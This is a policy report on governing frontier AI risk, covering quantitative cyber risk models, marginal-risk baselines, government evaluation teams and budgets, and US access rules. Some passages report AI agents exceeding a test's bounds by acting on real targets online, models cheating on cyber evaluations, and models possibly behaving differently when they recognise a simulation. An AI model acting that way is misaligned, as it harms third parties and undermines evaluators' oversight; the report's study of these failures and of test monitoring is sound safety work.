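Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts have a poor understanding of why models fail. The information needed to estimate risk is also split between companies, which see how people use their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. An evaluation avoids most of these problems because it tests only whether a model can do something.

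A developer that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they reduce it enough. It may also be far stricter about one danger than another without noticing. Suppose its biological capability threshold corresponds to one expected death a year and its cyber threshold to 100. Moving some effort from biology to cybersecurity would probably save lives, but nobody could tell this from the capability thresholds alone.

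Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold to choose the capability threshold. Someone first decides how much harm is acceptable. Analysts then work out what level of capability would cause more harm than that, and developers test their models for it. Setting the limit before the tests makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the analysts need a way to estimate harm from a test score.

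### From a test score to expected harm

A risk model provides that connection. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different kind of cyberattack. In simplified form, each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

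In an invented case, ten criminal groups each attack a certain kind of company five times a year. Each of the 50 attempts has a 0.2% chance of success, and a successful attack does £100 million of damage. On average, 0.1 attacks succeed each year, so the expected harm is £10 million a year. If a new AI model doubles the chance of success to 0.4%, it adds £10 million a year to the expected harm, for a total of £20 million.

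The quantities multiply, so modest changes can combine into a large one. If the new model also lets each group attack twice as often, the expected harm is £40 million. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. An attack might require getting into a network (20%), taking control of it (10%) and avoiding detection for long enough to do damage (10%), for an overall chance of 0.2%. An AI model that doubled the chance of success at each step would make the whole attack eight times as likely to succeed. A test of only one skill would miss most of that increase.

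Suppose that a government will accept at most £5 million of added harm. The chance of success can then rise to no more than 0.3%. Experts estimate the test score at which a model would raise it that far, and this score becomes the capability threshold. The threshold depends heavily on their judgement. If one expert thinks that a given score implies a 0.25% chance of success and another thinks it implies 0.6%, the first estimate puts the added harm at £2.5 million, half the limit, and the second puts it at £20 million, four times the limit.

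Murray and colleagues obtained such estimates for one of their nine models from nine cybersecurity experts. The experts gave figures with uncertainty ranges, discussed their disagreements, and then gave a second set. The scores came from two collections of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For the other eight models, AI systems gave the estimates in place of experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

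The AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine cases, and no single quantity explained the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success, and they disagreed more as the tasks became harder. The simulated experts usually predicted less added harm than the humans did, and with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They publish the figures so that critics can identify which number they dispute, which is impossible when experts only give ratings such as "high" or "moderate".

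Most risk models also treat the quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it too. Suppose a new AI model has an even chance of doubling the success rate at each of two steps and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of a fourfold increase is 25% if the two effects are independent and 50% if they always occur together. An analyst who assumed independence in the second case would understate the chance of the worst outcome by half.

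### What the inputs rest on

Jackson and colleagues suggest a Bayesian network, a risk model that can represent such connections. Arrows join its variables, and probabilities specify how each variable affects the next. When new evidence changes one probability, the rest of the network changes with it.

In one study they cite, people clicked on links in 12% of ordinary phishing messages and 54% of fully automated AI ones, about the same rate as for messages written by human experts. If, for illustration, AI wrote 40% of all phishing messages, the overall click rate would be 0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 12%, or about 29%. If an employee clicked on a message, there would be a 75% chance that AI wrote it (21.6 ÷ 28.8). If AI's share rose to 60%, the overall click rate would rise to about 37%.

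Jackson and colleagues sketched a larger network for phishing, with variables for the quality of the AI's writing, email filters and whether an employee opens the message. The network is an illustration, and they don't use it to estimate the risk from any actual model. They say a working version would need evidence from evaluations, attempts to defeat safeguards, reports on what criminals are doing, records of past attacks and studies of how employees behave, with expert judgement where data is missing.

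Each of these inputs has weaknesses. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. Security companies may exaggerate threats that their products address. Defences also change, and in the study that measured the 54% click rate, an AI model detected about 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Without one, two careful teams could reach different risk estimates from the same test score.

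*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants broadly agreed that test scores are better evidence that an ability exists than of how much harm it will do, and that evaluators should design tests around specific attack scenarios. They also expected governments to need several risk models instead of one. Two models might put the yearly damage at £10 million and £60 million, but both predict that better email filters would prevent more of it than staff training would. A government could then prioritise the filters without knowing which total was right.

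Participants disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. A detailed model can represent more of a real attack, but it needs more numbers, and many of those would be guesses. Some participants wanted to use AI systems as simulated experts because human experts are scarce and expensive. Others objected that nobody has shown the simulated estimates to be accurate, and that an AI system that recognised the purpose of the exercise might bias its answers about the danger of systems like itself. Participants also did not settle how often to update a risk model, though most thought that events such as the release of a much more capable AI system should prompt a revision.

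Validation is the hardest of these problems, because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Even the invented cyber case would be slow to check. About 90% of years would pass without a successful attack if the chance of success were 0.2%, and about 82% would if it were 0.4%. A year without one is therefore almost no evidence about whether the AI model doubled the chance of success.

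The workshop also pointed out that a risk model's total is often closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, because no list of scenarios is complete. A minimum is good enough for deciding which defence to improve first and for showing that an AI model is over the limit. But it can't show that the AI model is under the limit, which a developer seeking to release it would want to prove.

### Marginal risk

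The £10 million that the AI model added in the invented case is its marginal risk. To calculate it, analysts must choose a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers variously compare a new model with unaided people, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Anthropic used its competitors' models as the baseline in June, when it argued that they could find the same flaws as Fable.

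A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 20% to the risk from what is already available. Five releases that each use the full allowance would comply with the rule but multiply the risk by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, raising an expected harm of £10 million to £24.9 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the growth could be exponential, and objects most strongly when developers justify a downloadable model by comparing it with their previous one, since neither can be withdrawn after release.

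The figure of 2.5 is a worst case, in which each model adds new danger on top of the last. Five similar models may instead mostly help the same criminals do the same things. The rule's weakness is that it does not require anyone to find out which is happening.

The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that withholding it protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, and only deprives people of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for models with downloadable weights and recommends basing the level of scrutiny on how capable a model is relative to the frontier. A downloadable model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing before release and continued monitoring afterwards, while one far behind the frontier would need only light checks. The paper accepts that a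 comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because users can retrain a downloadable model and weaken its protections. It also reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

Koessler and colleagues likewise prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but want limits set in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A 20% allowance would permit £2 million of added harm when the baseline is £10 million and £200 million when it is £1 billion, so each developer could add more harm as the world became more dangerous. They also warn that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless.

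Marginal risk is a sound measure of what one release changes, but it is a poor test of whether the total risk is acceptable. A government could limit both. In the example, a ceiling of £15 million on the total would allow the first two releases but block the third, unless its developer added safeguards or someone else reduced the danger. The baseline should also depend on whether existing models can be withdrawn. A downloadable model can't be, so it belongs in the baseline. The developer of a closed model can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable, so one dangerous closed model is a weaker excuse for releasing another.

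A ceiling on total risk may be unfair to the company that reaches it, because that company may have contributed very little. If the total is already too high, blocking a model that adds nothing won't lower it. Governments would do better to pay for stronger defences or restrict the models that contribute most.

### Who should set the limit?

Developers mostly set their own thresholds, and even California's law leaves the choice to them. The case for this is that developers know their systems best and can revise a threshold within days of a surprising result. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, they might be obsolete within a year. Governments have not always shown better judgement either. The US, for example, began its suspension of Fable and Mythos 5 without any published criterion.

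This argument is convincing about tests but not about the acceptable level of harm. Someone can know how a model works without knowing how much danger strangers should have to bear for its benefits. A developer gains from a release, while much of the loss from a cyberattack would fall on hospitals, banks and patients who never agreed to the risk. Jackson and colleagues, in their phishing study, point out that people exposed to such involuntary risks have little direct control over them and that public pressure for safer standards builds slowly. A common limit would also keep a strict company from losing customers to a laxer one.

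Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define them. Governments can also consult the people affected. HSE received more than 150 responses to its proposals before publishing the final version of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the nuclear approach to other industries.

Nuclear regulation offers a way to divide the work. ONR publishes its risk targets, and the operator has to show that its plant is safe. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, the operator writes and owns the safety case, and ONR's inspectors judge whether it is adequate. If AI regulation worked the same way, a government would set the acceptable level of harm. Each developer would propose capability thresholds and safeguards that keep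 its models within that level, and would have to defend its reasoning. Developers could still replace an outdated test quickly, but they could not quietly raise the level of harm they accept.

Some workshop participants favoured a similar split, in which developers build the basic risk models and outside evaluators challenge those models with independent information. They added that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Governments would have to contribute what they know about attackers. Otherwise, a developer that guesses the number of criminal groups may be wrong by a factor of ten, and its estimate of harm would be wrong by the same factor.

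Governments may also set limits badly. A government that wants domestic AI companies to beat foreign rivals has a motive to accept optimistic estimates. Workshop participants considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models, but noted that governments had been able to press the panel towards cautious conclusions. Publishing the limit and the reasons for it would make later changes visible, though it would not prevent such pressure.

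While the estimates are this uncertain, even a well-chosen limit shouldn't automatically decide whether a model is released. The NRC rejected purely "risk-based" decisions for the same reason. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could instead require a company to notify the regulator, carry out deeper tests or obtain permission to proceed. If a model seemed likely to add £20 million of harm and the limit was £5 million, its developer would then have to persuade an official that the estimate was wrong or that the benefits justified an exception, and the official could refuse.

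## What it takes for a government to evaluate a frontier model

An official who doubts a developer's estimate of harm needs people who can test the model. Those people need money, computing power and a secure place to run dangerous experiments. They also need colleagues elsewhere in government who know how attackers work and how weapons are made.

A government can build a technical evaluation team quickly. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair what became AISI, the UK's science department employed one AI researcher. Less than a year later, AISI had over 30 technical researchers, and it now has more than 100. The US has a much smaller team, although most frontier developers are American.

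### One test, from arrival to report

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model about a week after testing began, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Four days was enough only because AISI had done most of the work before it received the model.

Building the test, the Zero Energy range, took the longest. If AISI had started its five months of work when OpenAI provided the model, the range would have been ready in April 2027.

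Next, the developer has to grant access, which UK testers cannot compel. To measure hacking ability, the testers also need a version of the model without the usual cyber safeguards. This version is more dangerous than the one the public will get, so they have to run it on isolated machines and control which staff can use it.

Engineers then connect the model to the software tools it will use in the test. AISI once spent two weeks improving such tools, more than three times the length of the whole November test. In a test as short as November's, testers mostly have to reuse tools built for earlier models, and they may miss what the new model could do with better ones.

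Running the test is the cheapest step. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 completed runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, at a median of $168 each. This is less than two days of an engineer's time at $350,000 a year, the rate IFP uses in its budget estimate for CAISI. The runs would have taken nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once if it did them all in the four-day period.

People then have to establish how the model succeeded or failed. IFP says evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it found a solution by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. AISI can't skip this step, since it has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In 2026 it released software to reduce the work, including Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did and choose which parts to read closely, and optstop, which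 ends a test once the result is precise enough.

Finally, the testers report to the developer, the rest of government and the public. After testing ended, OpenAI had roughly four days before the launch to act on anything AISI found. The public report came about two weeks after the launch.

Some important tests take longer than a government's early access to a model. In the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology, participants had up to eight weeks to complete their tasks. The American executive order of June 2026 asks developers for at most 30 days of access before trusted partners receive a model. With so little time, a government can run this kind of trial only on an older model, and then has to judge how much more dangerous the new one is.

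Testers may also need secret information. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, they have to know which steps are hard and which published instructions are wrong. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security expertise into their tests. IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the departments of Homeland Security and Energy, which would let it hire fewer specialists.

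### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

In July 2026 the UK's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved AISI from the science department, which he dissolved, to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

DSIT (2026) published the most recent official accounts a week before it was dissolved. It reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and that the department's research budget for the four years to 2029–30 included £240 million for AISI. This averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million a year that AISI gave as its funding. Unless another part of government adds money, AISI may have to test more capable models with a smaller budget, even before inflation.

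CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that asked Congress for more funding in April, put the total funding of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, at $1.85 billion. The $10 million from Congress is about 0.5% of that.

The Trump administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials. (IFP gives $27 million for the same request, but Gates runs NIST's budget office.) But the request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June, the House and Senate were still working on their versions of the budget.

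Transformer reports that a separate bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million for CAISI, the most that a House spending rule allowed. That is $8 million less than the administration requested. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, but they had not introduced it by July.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Current yearly funding | £66 million | About $15 million |
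| Planned funding | £240 million over four years | $28 million requested for 2027 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Pay | Below private-sector levels | Federal scale, with exceptions for senior specialists |
| Vulnerabilities credited in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Several | None |

In July, Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If the staff ratio also holds for technical staff, CAISI has only about 30 technical employees. They include highly regarded researchers such as Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

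Neither institute can match what AI companies pay. AISI has attracted leading researchers despite lower salaries, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). IFP bases its cost estimate for CAISI on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP thinks CAISI will have to use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more than that.

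The number of vulnerabilities that AISI has found in models is uncertain. The minister responsible for AI told Parliament in March that the institute had identified "a large number" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), while Cavanaugh and Camilleri say dozens. A count would be of limited use without the severity of each vulnerability, because one bypass that gets a model to help with biological weapons matters more than 20 that produce rude jokes.

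CAISI's work is even harder to count. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, although in July AISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it had conducted jointly with CAISI. CAISI's absence from developers' reports is some evidence that it finds less. But developers choose what to include, and CAISI may pass on its most sensitive findings in secret.

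The EU's AI Office is larger than CAISI, but its size is a poor guide to how many people can test a frontier model, because many of its staff do other work. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Only one of the original five units dealt with AI safety. The office also has to read companies' safety reports and enforce the law, which neither AISI nor CAISI does.

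### What $84 million would pay for

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations, compared its figures with staffing at AISI and similar bodies, and divided the work into four parts that together cost $52 million. It then added support staff and percentages for other costs. The amounts in the lower half of this table follow from those percentages and the total:

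| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, operations and other support staff | About $12.7 million |
| Overheads, at 10% of staff costs | About $6.5 million |
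| Outside contracts and grants, at 10% of staff costs and overheads | About $7.1 million |
| Computing, at 8% of staff costs and overheads | About $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **$84 million** |

The $350,000 cost of each technical employee is the $195,200 salary multiplied by about 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs. At that rate, CAISI's current $15 million would pay for about 43 people and nothing else. With IFP's percentages for overheads, contracts and computing, the $15 million would pay for about 33 people, including managers and support staff, and leave about $1 million for computing. With the same percentages, the full $84 million would pay for about 185 people.

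IFP also describes a "limited" CAISI costing $26 million, which could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but would have little time to work with other agencies, industry or foreign partners. The administration's $28 million request would fund roughly this version.

IFP already seems to have overestimated how long evaluations will last. It expects most to run "for many years before needing major updates", so CAISI could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work. But *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two models beat AISI's hardest cyber range in its first round of testing. The $24.6 million for evaluations and standards would pay for about 70 people. If CAISI has to replace its cyber tests every few months, many of those people will have to keep building new tests, and CAISI will need other staff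 to run them. Tests in slower-moving subjects may last longer.

The 8% for computing is harder to judge. At the prices of AISI's November test, $5.7 million would pay for about 34,000 runs on Zero Energy, far more than CAISI would need to find out whether new models can break into a network. But evaluators now let models work for much longer, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about 29 times as many tokens as AISI allowed in its 2025 experiment. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

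Computing becomes a serious constraint when testers look for rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in no more than one in 10,000 tasks, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial cost $168, one such test of one model would cost about $5 million, nearly the whole computing budget. Many safeguard tests use one short question and cost far less, but agents have caused the most trouble on long tasks.

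AISI has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't have to pay for all its computing from its £66 million budget. CAISI could save money if the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, shared them on similar terms. Public supercomputers are most useful for evaluating models with downloadable weights, since developers usually run their closed models on their own machines.

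Staff pay affects the estimate more than computing does. Nearly every other item is a percentage of staff costs, so the total changes in proportion to the average cost per employee. If that average were $450,000 instead of $350,000, the total would be $108 million. IFP acknowledges that using a single rate for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

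The estimate could also be too high for a government that only wants models tested. Of the $52 million for the four main parts, $38.3 million is for developing evaluations and standards and for running evaluations. Some of that pays for work on standards and on how foreign countries use AI. CAISI could also share tests with AISI, as the two did for Kimi K3, though each would still need people who understand the results.

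AISI's actual budget is a better guide to what CAISI needs than the share of UK government spending it represents. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it matched that share, but GPT-6.2 Astra is no harder to test in the US than in the UK, whatever each country spends on pensions or its army. AISI's budget is close to IFP's figure of $84 million for CAISI. This is weaker support for the figure than it seems, because IFP partly modeled its CAISI on AISI. If AISI has too few people, IFP's CAISI probably does too.

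### Testing can cause the harm it looks for

IFP's published breakdown has no separate item for keeping tests secure. AISI learned in the summer of 2026 how much work this takes.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. During a cyber test, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and limited its staff's access to the most capable models. It had the incident under control within about an hour and disclosed it publicly in August.

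The agents had been doing this since 25 July, so they went unnoticed for up to three days before the quick response. AISI had general security monitoring but no system for watching the test as it ran. When staff reviewed all 122 runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their investigation found no real-world harm from these actions. In several cases, avoiding harm depended on people outside AISI being careful, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

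AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, a common practice among evaluators that made the test dangerous. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also made mistakes in setting up the task, so in some runs the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

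AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, describes how AISI, with the NCSC's support, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of tests while they run, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access instead of granting it by default. After this first phase of work, AISI resumed most of its testing. In August, it said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

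The pause took up the time of several AISI teams and lasted about two months, including September, when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. An accident can therefore leave a government unable to run its most important tests just when a new model makes them urgent, and a country with one small team has no other team to take over.

Testers can reduce the danger by simulating the whole environment, as AISI did in its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra, where the model's attacks could not harm anybody. But a simulation is less realistic, and a model that recognises it may behave differently. A government therefore has to accept some danger or learn less about how a model acts in the real world.

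A government that holds unreleased models that lack safeguards also becomes a target for thieves. In July, AISI described how its engineers used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform. Such precautions take time from the scarce engineers who build and run the tests.

Ministers are giving AISI more to do. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI and the NCSC are working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says that it will also help develop technical standards for the industry, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. If it starts testing at that stage as well, it will have to examine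 the same model several times.

### Build the expertise or buy it?

A government can employ evaluators itself or pay companies and non-profits to do the work. AISI has done both from the beginning. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, written within months of the institute's launch, reported that it had two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 outside organisations. The security company SpecterOps later helped build Zero Energy, and RAND worked on the trial testing whether AI helps less skilled hackers.

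Contractors can pay market salaries and hire specialists whom a government needs for only a few months. They also help with busy periods. If three developers offered new models in the same fortnight, AISI could not recruit and vet extra civil servants in time, but it could call on firms it had already approved.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK to develop such firms. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. They suggest that AISI help define what a competent evaluator must be able to do, especially for systems in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK's national accreditation body then certify firms that meet the requirements. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which several other countries' institutes already use, would lower the cost of starting a firm.

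Their proposal would give the government more testers, but certified firms would also compete for private contracts. A firm that hopes for future work from OpenAI has a reason to test OpenAI's models leniently. A government could forbid such conflicts in its contracts, as the Illinois law forbids them for compliance auditors. Non-profits have less reason to please customers, but they draw on the same small group of experts, and some, like METR, have social ties to AI companies.

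Secrecy is the strongest reason to keep some testing inside government. A contractor can build a simulated company network without learning state secrets, but it can't easily test whether a model's answers contain the missing steps for a nuclear or biological weapon, because someone would have to tell its staff what those steps are. Developers may also be less willing to send an unreleased model to a firm that works for their competitors.

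A government that contracts out its evaluations still needs its own experts to specify the test, notice if the contractor gave the model too small a budget, and decide whether a surprising result is real. After CAISI signed voluntary testing agreements with developers in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which standards CAISI would use. Without clear standards, a contractor could deliver what it promised and still leave officials unsure whether the model was dangerous.

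Governments would probably do best to buy the work that takes months and involves few secrets, such as building cyber ranges and running trials with volunteers. Their own staff would test unreleased models, handle classified questions and interpret the results. The EU could divide the work similarly, because the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

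This division requires a fairly large team. By IFP's percentages, only about $1.3 million of CAISI's current $15 million is for contracts and grants, and its staff of roughly 30 would have to supervise the contractors as well as do their own testing. Contractors can also lose control of an agent, as AISI and several developers did in 2026. Officials who pay a firm to run a dangerous test need someone who can inspect the test's isolation and monitoring before it starts.

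## Who can compel access, and who can act on the findings

A government with excellent testers may still lack access to the models it wants to test. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI provided it, and no UK law could have compelled OpenAI to do so. Testers who do get access may find something alarming but have no authority to act on it.

### Four powers

A public body may have the power to examine a new model, publish its findings, require the developer to make changes, or stop the release, and it can hold any of these powers without the others. AISI examines many models but can only advise their developers. The US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, although no law obliged Anthropic to let the department test either model first.

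| Body | See a model | Publish findings | Require changes | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | If the developer agrees | Yes | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | If the developer agrees | White House stopped it from publishing model assessments in June 2026 | No | No |
| NSA (US) | If the developer agrees | Its benchmark is classified | No | No |
| Commerce Department's export-control officials (US) | No general power | Their June order was a private letter | As a condition of lifting controls | Through export controls |
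| European Commission | Yes, for models the AI Act covers | Within confidentiality rules | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| China's internet regulator | Yes, before a public launch in China | Publishes lists of approved services | Yes | Yes |

The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, whose testers need developers' consent, and export-control officials who can, in effect, shut a model down.

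### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the closest thing the US has to a general federal rule on access. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The section has no equivalent process for biological weapons or loss of control.

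Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", who get it early to protect critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. If a developer planned to release a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government testers could start on 1 September. They would have a month to test the model and another month to act on their findings before the public release.

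Nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that limit applies only to Section 3, and another provision leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to suspend Anthropic's models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's weaknesses for lawmakers. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find a danger. The briefing also notes that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems would attract attackers. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

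The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's benchmark omitted an important kind of attack, the director would use that benchmark to decide that a model skilled in the attack needs no review, and nobody outside a small circle of agencies would know enough to notice. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

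This would probably catch technical mistakes but do less to make the process independent of the government, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. That is easier, since a hospital or power company can meet a public standard without learning anything about the classified benchmark.

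### A rulebook that only the participants have read

On 4 August the White House went through its draft framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Officials finalised it that month, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

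Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked companies for models that were nearly ready to launch. Testing at that stage is more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to correct a problem that began in training.

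Under one reported provision, which goes further than most rules on internal use, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. If the report is accurate, a company that joined would lose some internal use of its best model for up to a month. That is a strong reason for a company competing closely with others to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

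The framework appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall after their release. Nolan notes that this would also leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Smaller American developers are concerned that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, described the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime".

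Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks most worry the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, because publishing how long a review lasts, who conducts it and what happens after a bad result would not help anyone break into a computer.

It is also unclear how much choice companies have. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases. These statements could both be true, because a government can control who receives a model early without formally approving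 its release.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

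1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
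4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is short and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

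An auditor under the accord would see the evidence, and a board committee could order changes or delay a release. But only the company and the firms it hires would hold these powers. Under the four layers, no government agency has a right to the auditor's report, and the company doesn't have to publish it. If a board decided that a danger was acceptable, officials might never hear about it. The accord still improves on the 2025 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, most of which didn't provide for internal auditors.

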